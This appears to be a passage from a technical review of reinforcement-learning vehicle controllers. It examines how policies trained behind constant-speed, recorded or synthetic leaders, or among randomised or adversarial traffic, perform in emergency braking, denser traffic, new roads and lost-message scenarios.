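Zhou, Peeta and colleagues compare reinforcement learning with behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy the accelerations of recorded drivers. They use the idea of identifiability, which asks whether the data allow only one set of parameters. A simple rule shows why this matters. Suppose the recorded driver follows

acceleration = k₁ × gap error + k₂ × (leader's speed − own speed)

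When the leader has held 20 m/s for a long time, the gap error, speed difference and acceleration are all zero. Any values of k₁ and k₂ fit such data, including values that would make the copy ignore a shrinking gap. Stop-and-go recordings help behaviour cloning because the errors are no longer zero when the leader slows down and speeds up, and a few different moments are then enough to determine both constants.

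A reinforcement learner's own actions produce speed and spacing errors, even behind a steady leader. If it accelerates at 1 m/s² for two seconds, it ends up 2 m/s faster than the leader and 2 m closer. Its reward then depends on what it does next, so it can learn to correct a short gap although the leader never changed speed. Zhou, Peeta and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learners do not need to train behind stop-and-go leaders. They also argue that such leaders can hinder learning, because the added variance in the training data makes the best policy harder to find. Their simulations supported these conclusions.

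Certainty equivalence, a standard result in control theory, supports the same conclusion. If the vehicles obey linear equations, the penalty grows with the square of the errors, and the leader's accelerations are random, independent of one another and zero on average, then the best control rule is the same with or without those accelerations. A policy that had learned it behind a steady leader would need no further training to follow a mildly erratic one.

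Emergency braking violates all three conditions. Braking force has a limit, so the equations are no longer linear. The harm from a crash is far greater than the square of a gap error. A leader that is braking hard now will probably still be braking a tenth of a second later.

### Whether exploration reaches emergency braking

In the 45 m braking test described earlier, the leader brakes from 30 m/s at 8 m/s², and the follower brakes at 6 m/s² after half a second. When the leader stops, the follower is about 20 m behind it and still moving at 10.5 m/s. A learner that tries small accelerations behind leaders at 20 to 30 m/s will never encounter that situation. It could if training included stationary leaders and some episodes started with the follower close and moving fast. Training with constant-speed leaders can therefore cover very different states, depending on how the episodes begin.

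Covering the right states still doesn't teach the policy to keep enough distance. When the leader never brakes, the only penalty for a short gap is the one the reward assigns to the gap itself. If the reward favours a headway of 1 s, the policy settles about 30 m behind a leader at 30 m/s, which is less than the 33.75 m it would need in the braking test. If the reward favours 1.5 s, the policy settles at 45 m and can stop in time. Whether it stops in time therefore depends on the headway the designer chose. Training behind leaders that brake hard would let crash penalties push the policy towards a longer gap.

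Constant-speed training causes another problem for connected controllers, many of which receive the leader's acceleration by radio. Behind a leader at constant speed, that input is always zero. Training adjusts the weights on an input in proportion to the input's size, so these weights normally keep their random starting values. When a leader in the test brakes at 8 m/s², the network multiplies this input by untrained weights. This is easy to fix by adding leaders that change speed to the training, or by leaving the input out.

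### Training behind synthetic leaders

The method behind the 2024 result comes from Hart, Okhrin and Treiber's 2021 paper, *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning*. They trained a follower that could accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at up to 9 m/s². It observed its own speed and acceleration, the leader's speed and the gap, and received no messages. In training, the leader's speed followed an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process with an average of 7.5 m/s, limited to between 0 and 16.6 m/s. Each episode lasted 50 s and began with a gap of 120 m and random speeds.

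In an artificial scenario, the follower approached a stationary leader from 200 m away, stopped about 2 m behind it, and followed it as it pulled away. When the leader then braked to a full stop at 9 m/s², the follower braked at up to about 5 m/s² and did not crash. The team also ran five copies of the follower in a line behind each of two leaders, one synthetic and one recorded in Naples. The variation in acceleration shrank towards the back of the line. With a single follower behind 15 Naples leaders in separate runs, the lowest TTC was 1.99 s, compared with 2.04 s for an IDM follower with matching settings.

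The full-braking test added sustained braking to what the controller had met in training. With the published settings, the synthetic leader's speed typically changes by about 1.2 m/s every tenth of a second, equivalent to an acceleration of 12 m/s². In nearly a quarter of time steps, the leader slows by more than it would when braking at 9 m/s². Training therefore included plenty of braking harder than in the test, but in short bursts that seldom lasted long enough to stop a fast leader.

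Avoiding a collision in this test was also fairly easy. The policy aims for a gap of 2 m plus 1.5 s of travel, or 24.5 m at 15 m/s. A leader braking at 9 m/s² from that speed stops in 12.5 m, so the follower has 37 m in which to stop. The simulated brakes act instantly, so steady braking at just over 3 m/s² is enough. At 30 m/s, with the same gap rule and a half-second delay before braking, the follower would need to brake at 5.5 m/s².

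The Naples runs show that the policy could handle real speed traces after training only on synthetic ones. However, the IDM handled them equally well, so the runs don't show a safety advantage for learning. Even if the 15 leaders were a random sample of such drivers, the upper bound on the crash probability would still be about 18%.

The reward may have made the policy more cautious than its designers intended. It penalised the policy when the braking needed to match the leader's speed exceeded a comfortable 2 m/s². But the printed formula for required braking omits the 2 in the denominator, like some of the formulas discussed in the previous section, so the penalty starts when the follower actually needs only 1 m/s². A team using the correct formula with the same threshold could get a policy that brakes later.

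In the 2024 study, policies trained on real driving data could collide in safety-critical situations, while the policy trained on synthetic leaders avoided accidents even under full braking. Hart, Okhrin and Treiber repeated the test with different reward settings and with leaders unlike those in training. They also found that conventional rewards can encourage a follower to approach other vehicles aggressively. Hart pursued the subject in a 2025 dissertation, *Robustness of reinforcement learning based autonomous driving technologies*.

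Recorded leaders brake harder than simulated ones. *Beyond Simulated Drivers* (2023) reports that 97% of the accelerations from a randomised IDM lay within 1 m/s² of zero, compared with only 37% of the real ones. The distribution of real accelerations also had smaller peaks at 3 to 4 m/s² of braking and acceleration. Braking at that rate is still far gentler than a full stop at 9 m/s², so a policy trained on typical recordings may never encounter such a stop.

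### How far both results can hold

The results are compatible if "different traffic conditions" means ordinary driving in one study and emergency braking in the other. A policy that learns to correct gap and speed errors behind a steady leader may also do so in moderate stop-and-go traffic. But it may not keep enough distance for a full stop, or respond sensibly when the leader suddenly stops.

Braking limits could also make results appear to disagree. Hart and colleagues complained in 2021 that earlier learned controllers had acceleration ranges too narrow for full braking. In their test, a follower travelling at 15 m/s and limited to braking at 3 m/s² would need 37.5 m to stop but have only 37 m, so it would crash however well it had trained. Braking limits probably don't explain the 2024 collisions, because Kumar and colleagues give that study's acceleration range as −5 to 2 m/s², and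 the same follower braking at 5 m/s² could stop in 22.5 m.

Both teams agree that recorded traffic is not the best training material for reinforcement learning, but one replaces it with constant-speed leaders, the simplest possible kind, and the other with synthetic leaders that behave more extremely. A direct comparison would train three policies behind constant-speed, recorded and synthetic leaders, with the same reward, braking limit and starting states. Testing all three on combinations of leader braking rates and starting gaps would show at what point, if at all, constant-speed training stops being enough. Until then, synthetic leaders are the safer choice for a controller that may face emergency braking, because the evidence for them includes full stops.

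### A learned correction with messages

Jiang and colleagues' CACC controller is connected and adds a learned correction to the IDM's acceleration. They chose this design because training was often unstable when the policy set the acceleration directly, and because they wanted a lower bound on performance.

The IDM provides such a bound only while the learned correction is small. If the IDM term is −6 m/s² and the correction is +3 m/s², the vehicle brakes at only 3 m/s². The printed formula does not limit the correction. A tester can log both terms to measure how much the correction contributes, and can cap it in emergencies to guarantee some of the IDM's braking.

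For the stop-and-go test, the team compared the plain IDM with two versions of the learned controller. Both used an algorithm called Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), which trains one network to choose actions and another to judge them. One version had no messages and trained with a single following vehicle. The other exchanged messages and trained with ten. The table compares results on the familiar I-80 leaders with those from the unseen scenario:

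| | IDM | DDPG | DDPG with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC below 4 s, I-80 | 201.6 | 280.6 | 106.3 |
| TTC below 4 s, unseen | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| TTC below 1.5 s, I-80 | 78.7 | 117.2 | 61.2 |
| TTC below 1.5 s, unseen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Damping ratio, I-80 | 0.667 | 0.546 | 0.498 |
| Damping ratio, unseen | 0.683 | 0.451 | 0.332 |

The damping ratio compares a follower's accelerations with the leader's, so lower is better. The controller with messages did best in every row, which is consistent with the team's claim that it generalises well. But the plain IDM, which is not learned, also had far fewer low TTC values in the unseen scenario. Unless the unseen runs were much shorter, the new scenario was less dangerous than the familiar one, which makes it a weak test of whether the controller's safety generalises.

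The differences between controllers in the unseen scenario are also tiny. For TTC below 1.5 s, the counts are 2, 1 and 0, and the paper does not state how many runs produced them. If they are time steps, the worst controller spent 0.2 s below the threshold. The paper describes DDPG without messages as less comfortable than the IDM, but DDPG's jerk was slightly lower, at 0.455 compared with 0.481 m/s³. The paper does not report a collision count.

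It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from communication. The version with messages had trained with ten vehicles rather than one. That alone could have exposed it to more varied leaders, since each vehicle follows another that is also learning. Training a ten-vehicle version with the messages switched off would separate the two effects.

#### From ten vehicles to twenty

Jiang and colleagues then ran the ten-vehicle policy in a line of 20. The count of TTC values below 1.5 s rose from 61.2 to 113.1, and the count below 4 s rose from 106.3 to 189.2. If these counts are totals for the whole line, the rate per vehicle fell slightly, because the line had twice as many vehicles. If they are averages per vehicle, the risk nearly doubled.

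The damping ratio rose from 0.498 to 0.521. If each vehicle shrinks the disturbance it receives, adding ten vehicles at the back should lower the ratio, whether it describes the last vehicle or the average. The small rise suggests that vehicles further back stopped damping the disturbance, or that those at the front behaved differently in the longer line. Results for each vehicle would show which happened.

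On the stricter TTC measure, DDPG without messages appears to do better in the line of 20, with a count of 84.7, but the comparison is unreliable because the paper's DDPG figures are inconsistent. For ten vehicles, one table gives DDPG counts of 280.6 and 117.2, while another gives 239.6 and 66.2. The second pair is identical to the first table's figures for the rule-based Krauss model, which suggests a copying error. The IDM's count rose from 78.7 to 194.2, so the policy with messages still compares well with the model it is built on.

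Other teams have combined learning with existing car-following models. Long and colleagues trained a correction to a physics-based controller. *EnsembleFollower* (2023) describes a learned agent that chooses among several car-following models or weights their outputs. Tests of these designs should include the underlying models on their own.

### New cases from five familiar datasets

The largest of these studies has many more test cases but changes much less. In *CAV-AHDV-CAV*, a project separate from their work on continual learning, Chen, Tiu and colleagues (2024) placed one human-driven vehicle between two CAVs. The rear CAV receives the front CAV's speed and spacing by radio, so it can start slowing before the human driver does. "AHDV" in the title refers to treating all the human-driven vehicles between the CAVs as one aggregated vehicle, although the experiments had only one.

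The team took 76,553 ten-second car-following cases from five collections of recordings, including NGSIM, highD and data from Waymo's automated cars. They trained on 70% of the cases and tested on the remaining 30%. Both parts came from the same collections, so the test was not zero-shot. Training on four collections and testing on the fifth would have been closer to a zero-shot test.

The learned controller crashed in 0.048% of test cases. Two neural networks trained without reinforcement learning crashed in 2.138% and 4.297%. These networks did not receive data from the front CAV, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the learning method from that of communication. The IDM did not receive the data either, and it never crashed.

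The 0.048% collision rate corresponds to 11 collisions in 64 hours of driving (about 23,000 test cases of ten seconds each), or about one every six hours. The IDM had no collisions with the same leaders and the same braking limit of 3 m/s², so the learned controller's collisions were avoidable. The IDM achieved this partly by keeping much longer gaps. Its typical deviation from the team's target gap was about 48 m, compared with 22 m for the learned controller.

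The paper's collision rate of 0.050% for the Waymo cases cannot be right, because the test had only about 199 of them and a single collision would make the rate about 0.5%. This error has little effect on the overall rate.

The controller's inputs may also create a risk, because it receives a weighted average of two speed differences, one relative to the human driver and one relative to the front CAV. If the weights are equal and the rear CAV is driving at 15 m/s, the human driver at 10 m/s and the front CAV at 20 m/s, the differences are +5 and −5 m/s. Their average is zero, even though the rear CAV is closing on the human driver at 5 m/s. The controller also receives a combined gap error, which may or may not reflect the danger. A useful zero-shot test would have the human driver brake for no reason visible to the front CAV. Training probably contained few such cases, because most recorded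 slowdowns pass from front to back.

Chen, Tiu and colleagues trained with only one random seed, and they acknowledge that lines with more human drivers still need testing.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have tested safety-critical braking more explicitly. Kumar and colleagues trained two intersection controllers behind both recorded and synthetic leaders, then tested them in critical situations involving other vehicles and traffic lights. Both controllers handled the situations, and the one trained with DDPG drove more smoothly. This supports the case for synthetic leaders in a setting where vehicles often stop. But the design also includes action masking, which blocks certain actions to avoid collisions, so the result reflects the policy and the mask together.

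Some teams design controllers specifically for emergencies. Chen, Gong and Yang (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance*, considered the vehicle behind as well as the one ahead, because braking hard to avoid one collision can cause another. *How to Brake?* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to emergency braking in lines of connected vehicles, and also aims to reduce harm when a collision is unavoidable. A controller trained on emergency stops has already seen them, so a zero-shot test would have to change something else, such as the number of vehicles or the reliability of the messages.

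The clearest recent figures come from *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Its controller drives a single vehicle on a three-lane motorway without using communication. It chooses an acceleration every 0.1 s and decides whether to change lanes every 2 s. The "knowledge" is the IDM and MOBIL, a standard rule that allows a lane change if it is safe and saves enough braking or speeds the driver up. The "data" part is two networks trained on highD recordings. One predicts where the vehicles ahead will be over the next two seconds, and the other predicts human lane changes.

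The team trained the controller in simulated traffic calibrated to highD, then made two changes. In one test, a vehicle 100 to 300 m ahead braked to a standstill, waited three seconds and drove on. In the other, traffic flow rose by half, from 886 to 1,329 vehicles per hour per lane. The paper presents these as tests of generalisation but does not explicitly state that the parameters stayed frozen. The collision rates were:

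| Controller | Familiar traffic | Emergency braking | Denser traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues' controller | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Learned, without built-in rules | 1.4% | 24.8% | 1.8% |
| Learned, with MOBIL | 2.7% | 24.1% | 1.8% |
| IDM and MOBIL, no learning | 0% | not reported | not reported |

The collision rates in the emergency test correspond to about 10 collisions in 1,000 episodes for one controller and about 248 and 241 for the two comparison controllers, far too large a difference to be chance. The comparison controllers looked acceptable in familiar traffic, where their collision rates were below 3%, so testing them only there would have missed their failure in about a quarter of emergency stops.

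The density test is much less informative. If it also had 1,000 episodes, the rise in collision rate from 0.1% to 0.3% means three collisions instead of one, which could easily be chance. One comparison controller did slightly worse in denser traffic and the other slightly better. Denser traffic slowed all three controllers, which may have offset some of the extra risk.

Neither test includes the most important comparison, which is with the combination of IDM and MOBIL. In familiar traffic, that combination had no collisions, though it averaged 147 km/h compared with 159 km/h for the learned controller. Without its results under emergency braking, a reader cannot tell whether learning improved safety there or only recovered some of the safety that the simple rules already provided.

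The controller could also avoid a collision by changing lanes. At its average speed of 154 km/h in the emergency test, its maximum braking of 5 m/s² would bring it to a stop in about 183 m. A vehicle 100 m ahead, travelling at 130 km/h and braking at 8 m/s², would stop after another 81 m, or 181 m from the controller's starting point, so braking alone would just fail to prevent a collision. From 300 m, the controller would have ample room. The test therefore included both easy cases and cases that were nearly impossible without steering, and the overall rate of 1.0% combines them. Reporting results for each starting distance, with runs that ended in a lane change listed separately, would show more clearly how well the controller brakes.

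The emergency test also doesn't show which part of the design helped. In familiar traffic, removing trajectory prediction raised the collision rate from 0.1% to 2.6%, and removing the lane-change guidance as well raised it to 3.4%. The team didn't repeat these removals in the emergency test, where prediction may work less well. A vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s² for two seconds ends up 16 m short of where it would be at constant speed, and the prediction network, which trained on ordinary motorway driving, may not anticipate that. The controller may have avoided most collisions because its predictions updated quickly, or because the lane-change rules guided it into a free lane.

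Compared with the studies from 2024 and earlier, this work adds a hard test with enough runs to distinguish the controllers, and it lets the follower steer around danger. It adds no evidence about communication. Among the studies here, only Jiang and colleagues tested a connected controller on a new kind of leader behaviour, and even the plain IDM had few near misses in their scenario. The evidence on emergency braking comes mainly from vehicles that relied on their own observations.

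The table shows what each test changed and what stayed the same:

| Study | Training | Changed in the test | Left fixed | Data from other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 2024 | constant-speed leaders | leader's speed pattern | car-following task, in simulation | not specified |
| Hart and colleagues, 2021 | synthetic random leaders | full braking; Naples recordings | single lane, instant brakes | no |
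| Jiang and colleagues, stop-and-go | I-80 leaders | large speed changes in fast traffic | IDM base model | yes |
| Jiang and colleagues, longer line | ten vehicles | 20 vehicles | IDM base model, policy shared by all vehicles | yes |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | 70% of cases from five datasets | individual cases only | datasets, one human driver between CAVs | yes |
| Kumar and colleagues, 2025 | recorded and synthetic leaders | critical braking and signal situations | action masking, simple vehicle physics | no |
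| Fang and colleagues, braking | simulated motorway traffic | sudden stop 100 to 300 m ahead | road, human-driver models | no |
| Fang and colleagues, density | simulated motorway traffic | 50% more traffic | road, human-driver models | no |

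## What tests with unseen surrounding traffic found

A leader in a single lane can only speed up or slow down. Surrounding vehicles can also change lanes into a gap, refuse to open one, or be more numerous than in training. Researchers have tested frozen policies with new kinds of simulated driver, denser traffic, fewer CAVs and new roads. The policies handled some of these changes far better than others, and how well they did often depended on the traffic they had trained in.

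### Randomising the simulated drivers

Lin, Xie and Liu (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicle Decision and Control through Reinforcement Learning with Traffic Flow Randomization*, trained policies among simulated drivers who differed from one another, a technique that researchers call domain randomisation. They used SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, with the IDM for following and a second rule for lane changes. The method works like this:

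1. The researchers choose seven parameters of the two rules and set a range for each. The desired time headway, for example, runs from 0.5 to 1.5 s, and the top speed from 7.33 to 9.33 m/s.
2. Each time the simulator creates a vehicle, it draws every parameter from a normal distribution centred on the middle of its range. The standard deviation is a sixth of the range's width, so 99.7% of draws fall inside.
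3. The vehicle keeps its values for the whole episode.
4. The policy trains among these vehicles as usual. It observes their speeds and positions but not their parameters, so it has to do well on average over all the drivers it might be facing.

The team trained policies for two tasks, merging from a slip road and driving on a straight two-lane road. For each task, one policy trained among identical drivers with default parameters and one among randomised drivers. A third trained in what the team calls high-fidelity traffic, where vehicles near the controlled one plan five seconds ahead and pick the best of many possible paths. Every policy then drove 1,000 episodes in each kind of traffic. The table gives the percentage of episodes without a collision:

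| Task and test traffic | Trained among identical drivers | Trained in high-fidelity traffic | Trained among randomised drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, identical | 98.5 | 76.4 | 91.6 |
| Merging, high-fidelity | 95.2 | 97.5 | 98.2 |
| Merging, randomised | 56.0 | 66.7 | 99.3 |
| Two lanes, identical | 100 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Two lanes, high-fidelity | 98.9 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Two lanes, randomised | 80.4 | 89.0 | 99.4 |

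The merging policy trained among identical drivers crashed in 44% of episodes when tested among randomised ones. Differences in top speed seem to have caused most of the failures, even though nearly all the randomised drivers had a top speed within 1 m/s of the default. When Lin and colleagues randomised everything in training except top speed, the success rate among fully randomised drivers was still only 65%. Identical drivers tend to keep the spacing they enter with, so the policy trained among them may have learned to aim for gaps that stay the same size.

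The high-fidelity traffic is the true zero-shot test for the randomised policies. In that traffic, the randomised merging policy crashed in 18 of 1,000 episodes, compared with 48 for the policy trained among identical drivers. On the two-lane road, the counts were 1 and 11. Chance variation between episodes probably doesn't explain these differences, but each figure appears to come from a single trained policy, so they are weaker evidence about the training method.

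Randomised training also led to more crashes among identical drivers. The randomised merging policy crashed 84 times in 1,000 episodes there, compared with 15 for the policy trained in that traffic. Even though all five car-following defaults lie exactly in the middle of their randomised ranges, the randomised policy had never trained in traffic where every driver had the default values at once. A policy can learn to wait for one of the wide gaps in randomised traffic, but a stream of identical drivers may not have any.

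The randomised policy also scored lower on the team's own reward, which penalises jerk, off-centre positioning in the gap, and forcing the vehicle behind to brake. In high-fidelity traffic its average reward was −0.0069, compared with 0.0029 for the policy trained among identical drivers, even though it crashed less often. This result doesn't match the paper's summary, which lists better rewards as well as better success rates. Training a merging policy took about an hour with or without randomisation, and 3.5 hours in high-fidelity traffic.

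The team then increased the density of the high-fidelity traffic. On the two-lane road, vehicles entered at 0.14 per second in training and at up to 0.20 per second in the test. The policy trained among identical drivers succeeded in 98.9% of episodes at 0.14, 93.9% at 0.18 and 66.5% at 0.20, so a test that stopped at 0.18 would have missed most of the drop. The randomised policy stayed at 99.8% or higher. It drove slightly slower at the highest density, at 15.2 m/s against 15.8 m/s, so some of its safety may come from caution. The paper calls this road a freeway, but the surrounding vehicles had top speeds of about 30 km/h, so the results are weak evidence about motorway driving.

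### Training against opposition

Randomised drivers behave the same way whether or not the policy is about to crash. In adversarial training, the surrounding vehicles learn to make the policy fail. The difficulty is keeping them from becoming too aggressive, because the policy learns little about ordinary traffic from vehicles that ram it at every opportunity.

Zhang and colleagues limited the opposition by working through social value orientation, an angle c that describes how much a driver cares about others. Each vehicle tries to maximise

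cos(c) × own reward + sin(c) × average reward of the others

A vehicle with an angle of 0° considers only its own reward, and one with an angle of 90° considers only the rewards of the others. Suppose that rushing through a gap gives a vehicle a reward of 1 and the others an average of −0.5, while waiting gives everyone 0. The vehicle then does better by rushing if its angle is below about 63° and by waiting if it is above.

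Training has two stages. In the first, all vehicles learn to drive together. Each has a random angle, which it truthfully shares with its neighbours. In the second, the researchers stop training the surrounding vehicles and place a new learner among them. A separate network sends each nearby vehicle a false angle for the learner. The network and the learner take turns training, the network to lower the learner's reward and the learner to raise it. The surrounding vehicles may misjudge what the learner will do, but they still drive as they learned to in the first stage and get no reward for hitting it. The learner receives no angles, so it needs no communication after training.

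The team measured how hard this opposition was by comparing it with direct attackers, vehicles whose own driving can be trained to make the learner fail. The table shows success rates in per cent for two policies that had trained without any opposition:

| Road | IDM-trained policy, cooperative traffic | Cooperatively trained policy, same traffic | Same policy, false angles | Same policy, direct attackers |
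|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 76.5 | 87.2 | 85.2 | 51.4 |
| Bottleneck | 52.0 | 91.2 | 85.2 | 2.4 |
| Merge | 64.5 | 84.8 | 80.2 | 8.4 |
| Roundabout | 75.0 | 87.8 | 84.7 | 17.0 |

"Cooperative traffic" here means the traffic from the first stage. The first column is a zero-shot test, and it shows that training among IDM drivers prepared a policy poorly for vehicles that negotiate. At the bottleneck, where vehicles have to take turns, the policy succeeded barely half the time. Across all the policies the team tested this way, false angles lowered success by 1 to 6 percentage points, and direct attackers lowered it by 21 to 89.

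In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested their six policies, each trained in a different kind of traffic, on all four roads in four kinds of traffic without opposition, running 192,000 episodes. Opposition in training helped only when it was mild. The policy trained with false angles had the highest success rate on all four roads. The one trained against direct attackers transferred worst, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to attacks so strong that normal interaction disappeared.

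The researchers describe all four kinds of test traffic as unseen by their best policy, but vehicles in one kind, the cooperative traffic, use the same frozen driving network that surrounded the policy in training. They differ only in receiving true angles. The other three kinds are a fairer test. All four roads also appeared in training, so the experiment did not test new layouts. The method takes more work than randomisation because the researchers must first train a population of drivers, then train the learner and its opponent in turn.

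### Fewer automated vehicles

A fleet of CAVs will grow slowly, so a policy may have to work at many penetration rates. In *Learning Eco-Driving Strategies at Signalized Intersections*, the fuel-saving policy that had trained only among CAVs drove in mixed traffic at a single simulated intersection where no vehicle turned. The human drivers were identical IDM drivers, IDM drivers with random noise, or noisy drivers whose parameters also varied. This table converts the published percentages to millilitres of fuel per vehicle, with the savings in brackets:

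| Share of CAVs | Identical drivers | Noisy drivers | Noisy and varied drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 116 | 117 | 128 |
| 25% | 105 (9.4%) | 108 (7.3%) | 113 (12.0%) |
| 50% | 100 (13.4%) | 102 (12.9%) | 107 (16.3%) |
| 75% | 99 (15.0%) | 98 (16.0%) | 99 (22.6%) |
| 100% | 95 (17.8%) | 95 (18.4%) | 95 (25.5%) |

The policy still saved fuel among drivers it was not trained with. Its percentage savings were largest among varied drivers because those drivers waste more fuel to begin with. Even with 25% CAVs, vehicles used the most fuel in that traffic. For fuel, the abstract's claim that 25% CAVs bring at least half of the full benefit holds only among identical drivers. The paper includes no policy trained at 25% CAVs, so a reader can't tell how much of the lost saving comes from unfamiliar drivers and how much from having fewer vehicles to control.

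Training with 100% CAVs may not be the best preparation for mixed traffic. *Learning a Robust Multiagent Driving Policy for Traffic Congestion Reduction*, by Zhang, Macke and colleagues, studies automated vehicles that ease congestion where a slip road joins a motorway. The vehicles do not exchange messages. The team trained 30 policies, one for each combination of three traffic volumes, five penetration rates between 10% and 100%, and two placements of the automated vehicles (even or random). They tested every policy with the same 100 random seeds.

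Training with 30% automated vehicles gave the best results over much of the tested range of 0% to 40%. The team suggests that this mix provides enough automated vehicles to learn from and enough human drivers to learn about. Placing the automated vehicles randomly during training also worked better than placing them evenly, including in tests where they were placed evenly. The best policy was trained with random placement, 30% automated vehicles and the heaviest traffic. It improved on all-human traffic with as few as 1% automated vehicles.

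That 1% figure is a development-set result, because the team chose the policy on the same single-lane merge. Finding the policy took about 210 hours of training, roughly seven per candidate.

### New roads

The stricter test ran the chosen policy on roads that were not used in training. The first road had two slip roads, 200 to 800 m apart. At every distance, the policy let more vehicles through than all-human traffic did, but its advantage was smaller when the slip roads were closer together. The second road had an extra lane on the left, and 10% of the vehicles in the right lane were automated. The policy increased the flow at every traffic volume tested. Part of the benefit came from the left lane, because fewer drivers moved into it to escape the queue on the right.

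Zhang, Macke and colleagues had reason to expect worse, since an earlier hand-written controller had failed to reduce congestion on a two-lane ring road. But in their test, no automated vehicle drove in the left lane, and all human drivers were equally aggressive. Lin and colleagues found that small differences between drivers could ruin a merging policy, so the obvious next test would be to vary the drivers. Zhang, Macke and colleagues measured flow and speed, which do not show how safely the vehicles merged.

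Yan and Wu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Autonomy Intersections*, enlarged the road network instead. They trained controlled vehicles to manage traffic at intersections with no signals and no turning traffic. Without being told to, the vehicles learned to act like a traffic light, holding back one stream while a group from the other crossed. Yan and Wu trained the policy on a network of two intersections with 16 combinations of traffic volume, then ran it on a three-by-three grid.

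The policy could run on the large grid because each vehicle observes only its own intersection, so the inputs and the neural network stay the same as the grid grows. On that grid, the policy beat the ordinary baselines, including fixed signals with equal phases and signals that respond to queues. However, its flow fell further below that of an ideal signal than it had in the small road network, especially in heavy traffic. The baselines also declined, so part of the loss is due to the large grid being a harder problem.

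The road layout may be another cause of the decline. In the training network, one road crosses two others and vehicles enter each road at equal intervals, so at least one of the two streams at every intersection arrives evenly spaced. In the grid, four of the nine intersections receive both streams from other intersections, already bunched. Reporting the flow at those four separately would show whether they caused the decline.

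Neither result is good evidence of safety. Yan and Wu's reward subtracts as much for one collision as it adds for five vehicles leaving the network. A policy could therefore increase its total reward by causing one more collision if six more vehicles left the network as a result.

### IntersectionZoo

Each of these road tests used one or two layouts drawn by the researchers. Jayawardana and colleagues built *IntersectionZoo* from real road layouts in ten US cities, taking lanes and speed limits from OpenStreetMap, gradients from geological surveys and traffic volumes from transport departments. Each scenario also specifies a mix of vehicle types, the temperature and humidity, and a share of CAVs between 0% and 100%.

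The team first trained and tested five learning methods within the same city, with a third of the vehicles controlled. For comparison they ran GLOSA, a simple commercial rule that slows a vehicle early so that it glides towards a red light instead of stopping. The emission savings over human-like driving were small:

| Method | Saving in Salt Lake City (282 intersections), per cent | Saving in Atlanta (621 intersections), per cent |
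|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 0 | 4.47 |
| DDPG | 2.95 | 2.84 |
| GLOSA, not learned | 0.95 | 2.30 |
| MAPPO | 0.61 | 1.11 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| GCRL | 0 | 0 |

MAPPO and MADDPG extend PPO and DDPG to several vehicles, and GCRL passes information between vehicles through a network. Only three of the ten learned results beat GLOSA. Even these may be optimistic, because the team trained each method with four seeds and reported the best policy. The zero scores are partly due to the scoring rule, which cancels any saving where fewer vehicles get through.

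The team then moved the PPO and DDPG policies from Salt Lake City to Atlanta, where both performed poorly. DDPG's failure is more informative because the policy had saved slightly more in Salt Lake City than the Atlanta-trained DDPG policy saved in Atlanta. Its good score in the city where it was trained did not predict success in a new one.

A third experiment tested new combinations of familiar features. The researchers generated intersections by drawing values for seven features from set ranges, such as 100 to 600 vehicles per hour and lanes of 100 to 775 m. They excluded one block of combinations from training, defined by narrower ranges such as 400 to 500 vehicles per hour and lanes of 325 to 500 m, and tested the policies only on that block. Both policies did worse than human-like driving in most cases.

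The policies probably did badly in this block because they had not learned the task well anywhere. The block is too small to show that they failed to recombine what they had learned. If the simulator draws each feature evenly and independently, only about one intersection in 7,400 falls inside the block, so leaving it out would remove less than one of the 5,000 episodes in a training run on average. Testing the policies on intersections just outside the block would show whether they do badly there too.

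*IntersectionZoo* cannot show whether a policy is safe in an unfamiliar city, because built-in rules prevent unsafe actions under its standard objective. The savings it reports are small compared with the 18% of fuel that the eco-driving policy saved at one intersection, although the two studies use different measures and penetration rates.

### Lost, late and out-of-range messages

None of the tests so far interrupted the flow of information. A policy that handles new drivers and roads may still fail when a message doesn't arrive, and the design of its inputs can make this worse.

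Under Yan and Wu's policy, each vehicle needs the speed and position of certain vehicles on the crossing road, which its own sensors may not be able to detect. When there is no such vehicle, the software fills the input with a default value. If it used the same default for a lost message, the policy would receive the same input for an approaching vehicle as for an empty road. Keeping the last known value is safer, but at the 13 m/s speed limit, a position that is half a second old is wrong by 6.5 m, which is more than the length of a car. Giving the policy the age of each message would let it distinguish between an empty road, a lost message and a late one, but only if training included late and lost messages.

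The pattern of losses matters as much as the rate. Suppose a vehicle sends ten messages a second and the tester drops 10% of them at random. The chance of losing any given five in a row is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so a half-second gap would occur about once in three hours of driving. A lorry that blocks the signal for half a second produces the same gap every time it passes. A test with random losses can therefore have a high loss rate but no serious interruptions.

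Communication range limits what a policy can achieve even when every message arrives. On the road with two slip roads, vehicles approaching the first could not observe the queue at the second, and the team attributes the smaller benefit at short distances to this. For example, a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s might be 250 m from a traffic light that will turn green in 20 s. If it learns the timing at once, it can slow to an average of 12.5 m/s and arrive on green. If the light's messages reach only 50 m, the vehicle will already have travelled for 13.3 s at 15 m/s and must then average 7.5 m/s. Much of the fuel saving would be lost, even though the policy made no mistake.

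In a longer line of vehicles, more of them are out of range of any one sender. When Jiang and colleagues doubled their CACC line from 10 vehicles to 20, communication was still perfect, so the test did not show how interruptions would affect the longer line.

### Much larger training runs

The policies above trained on very little driving. The two-lane policies of Lin and colleagues trained for 400,000 steps of 0.1 seconds, which is about 11 hours, or roughly 600 km at their typical speed. By contrast, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy over 1.6 billion km in GIGAFLOW, a simulator from Apple.

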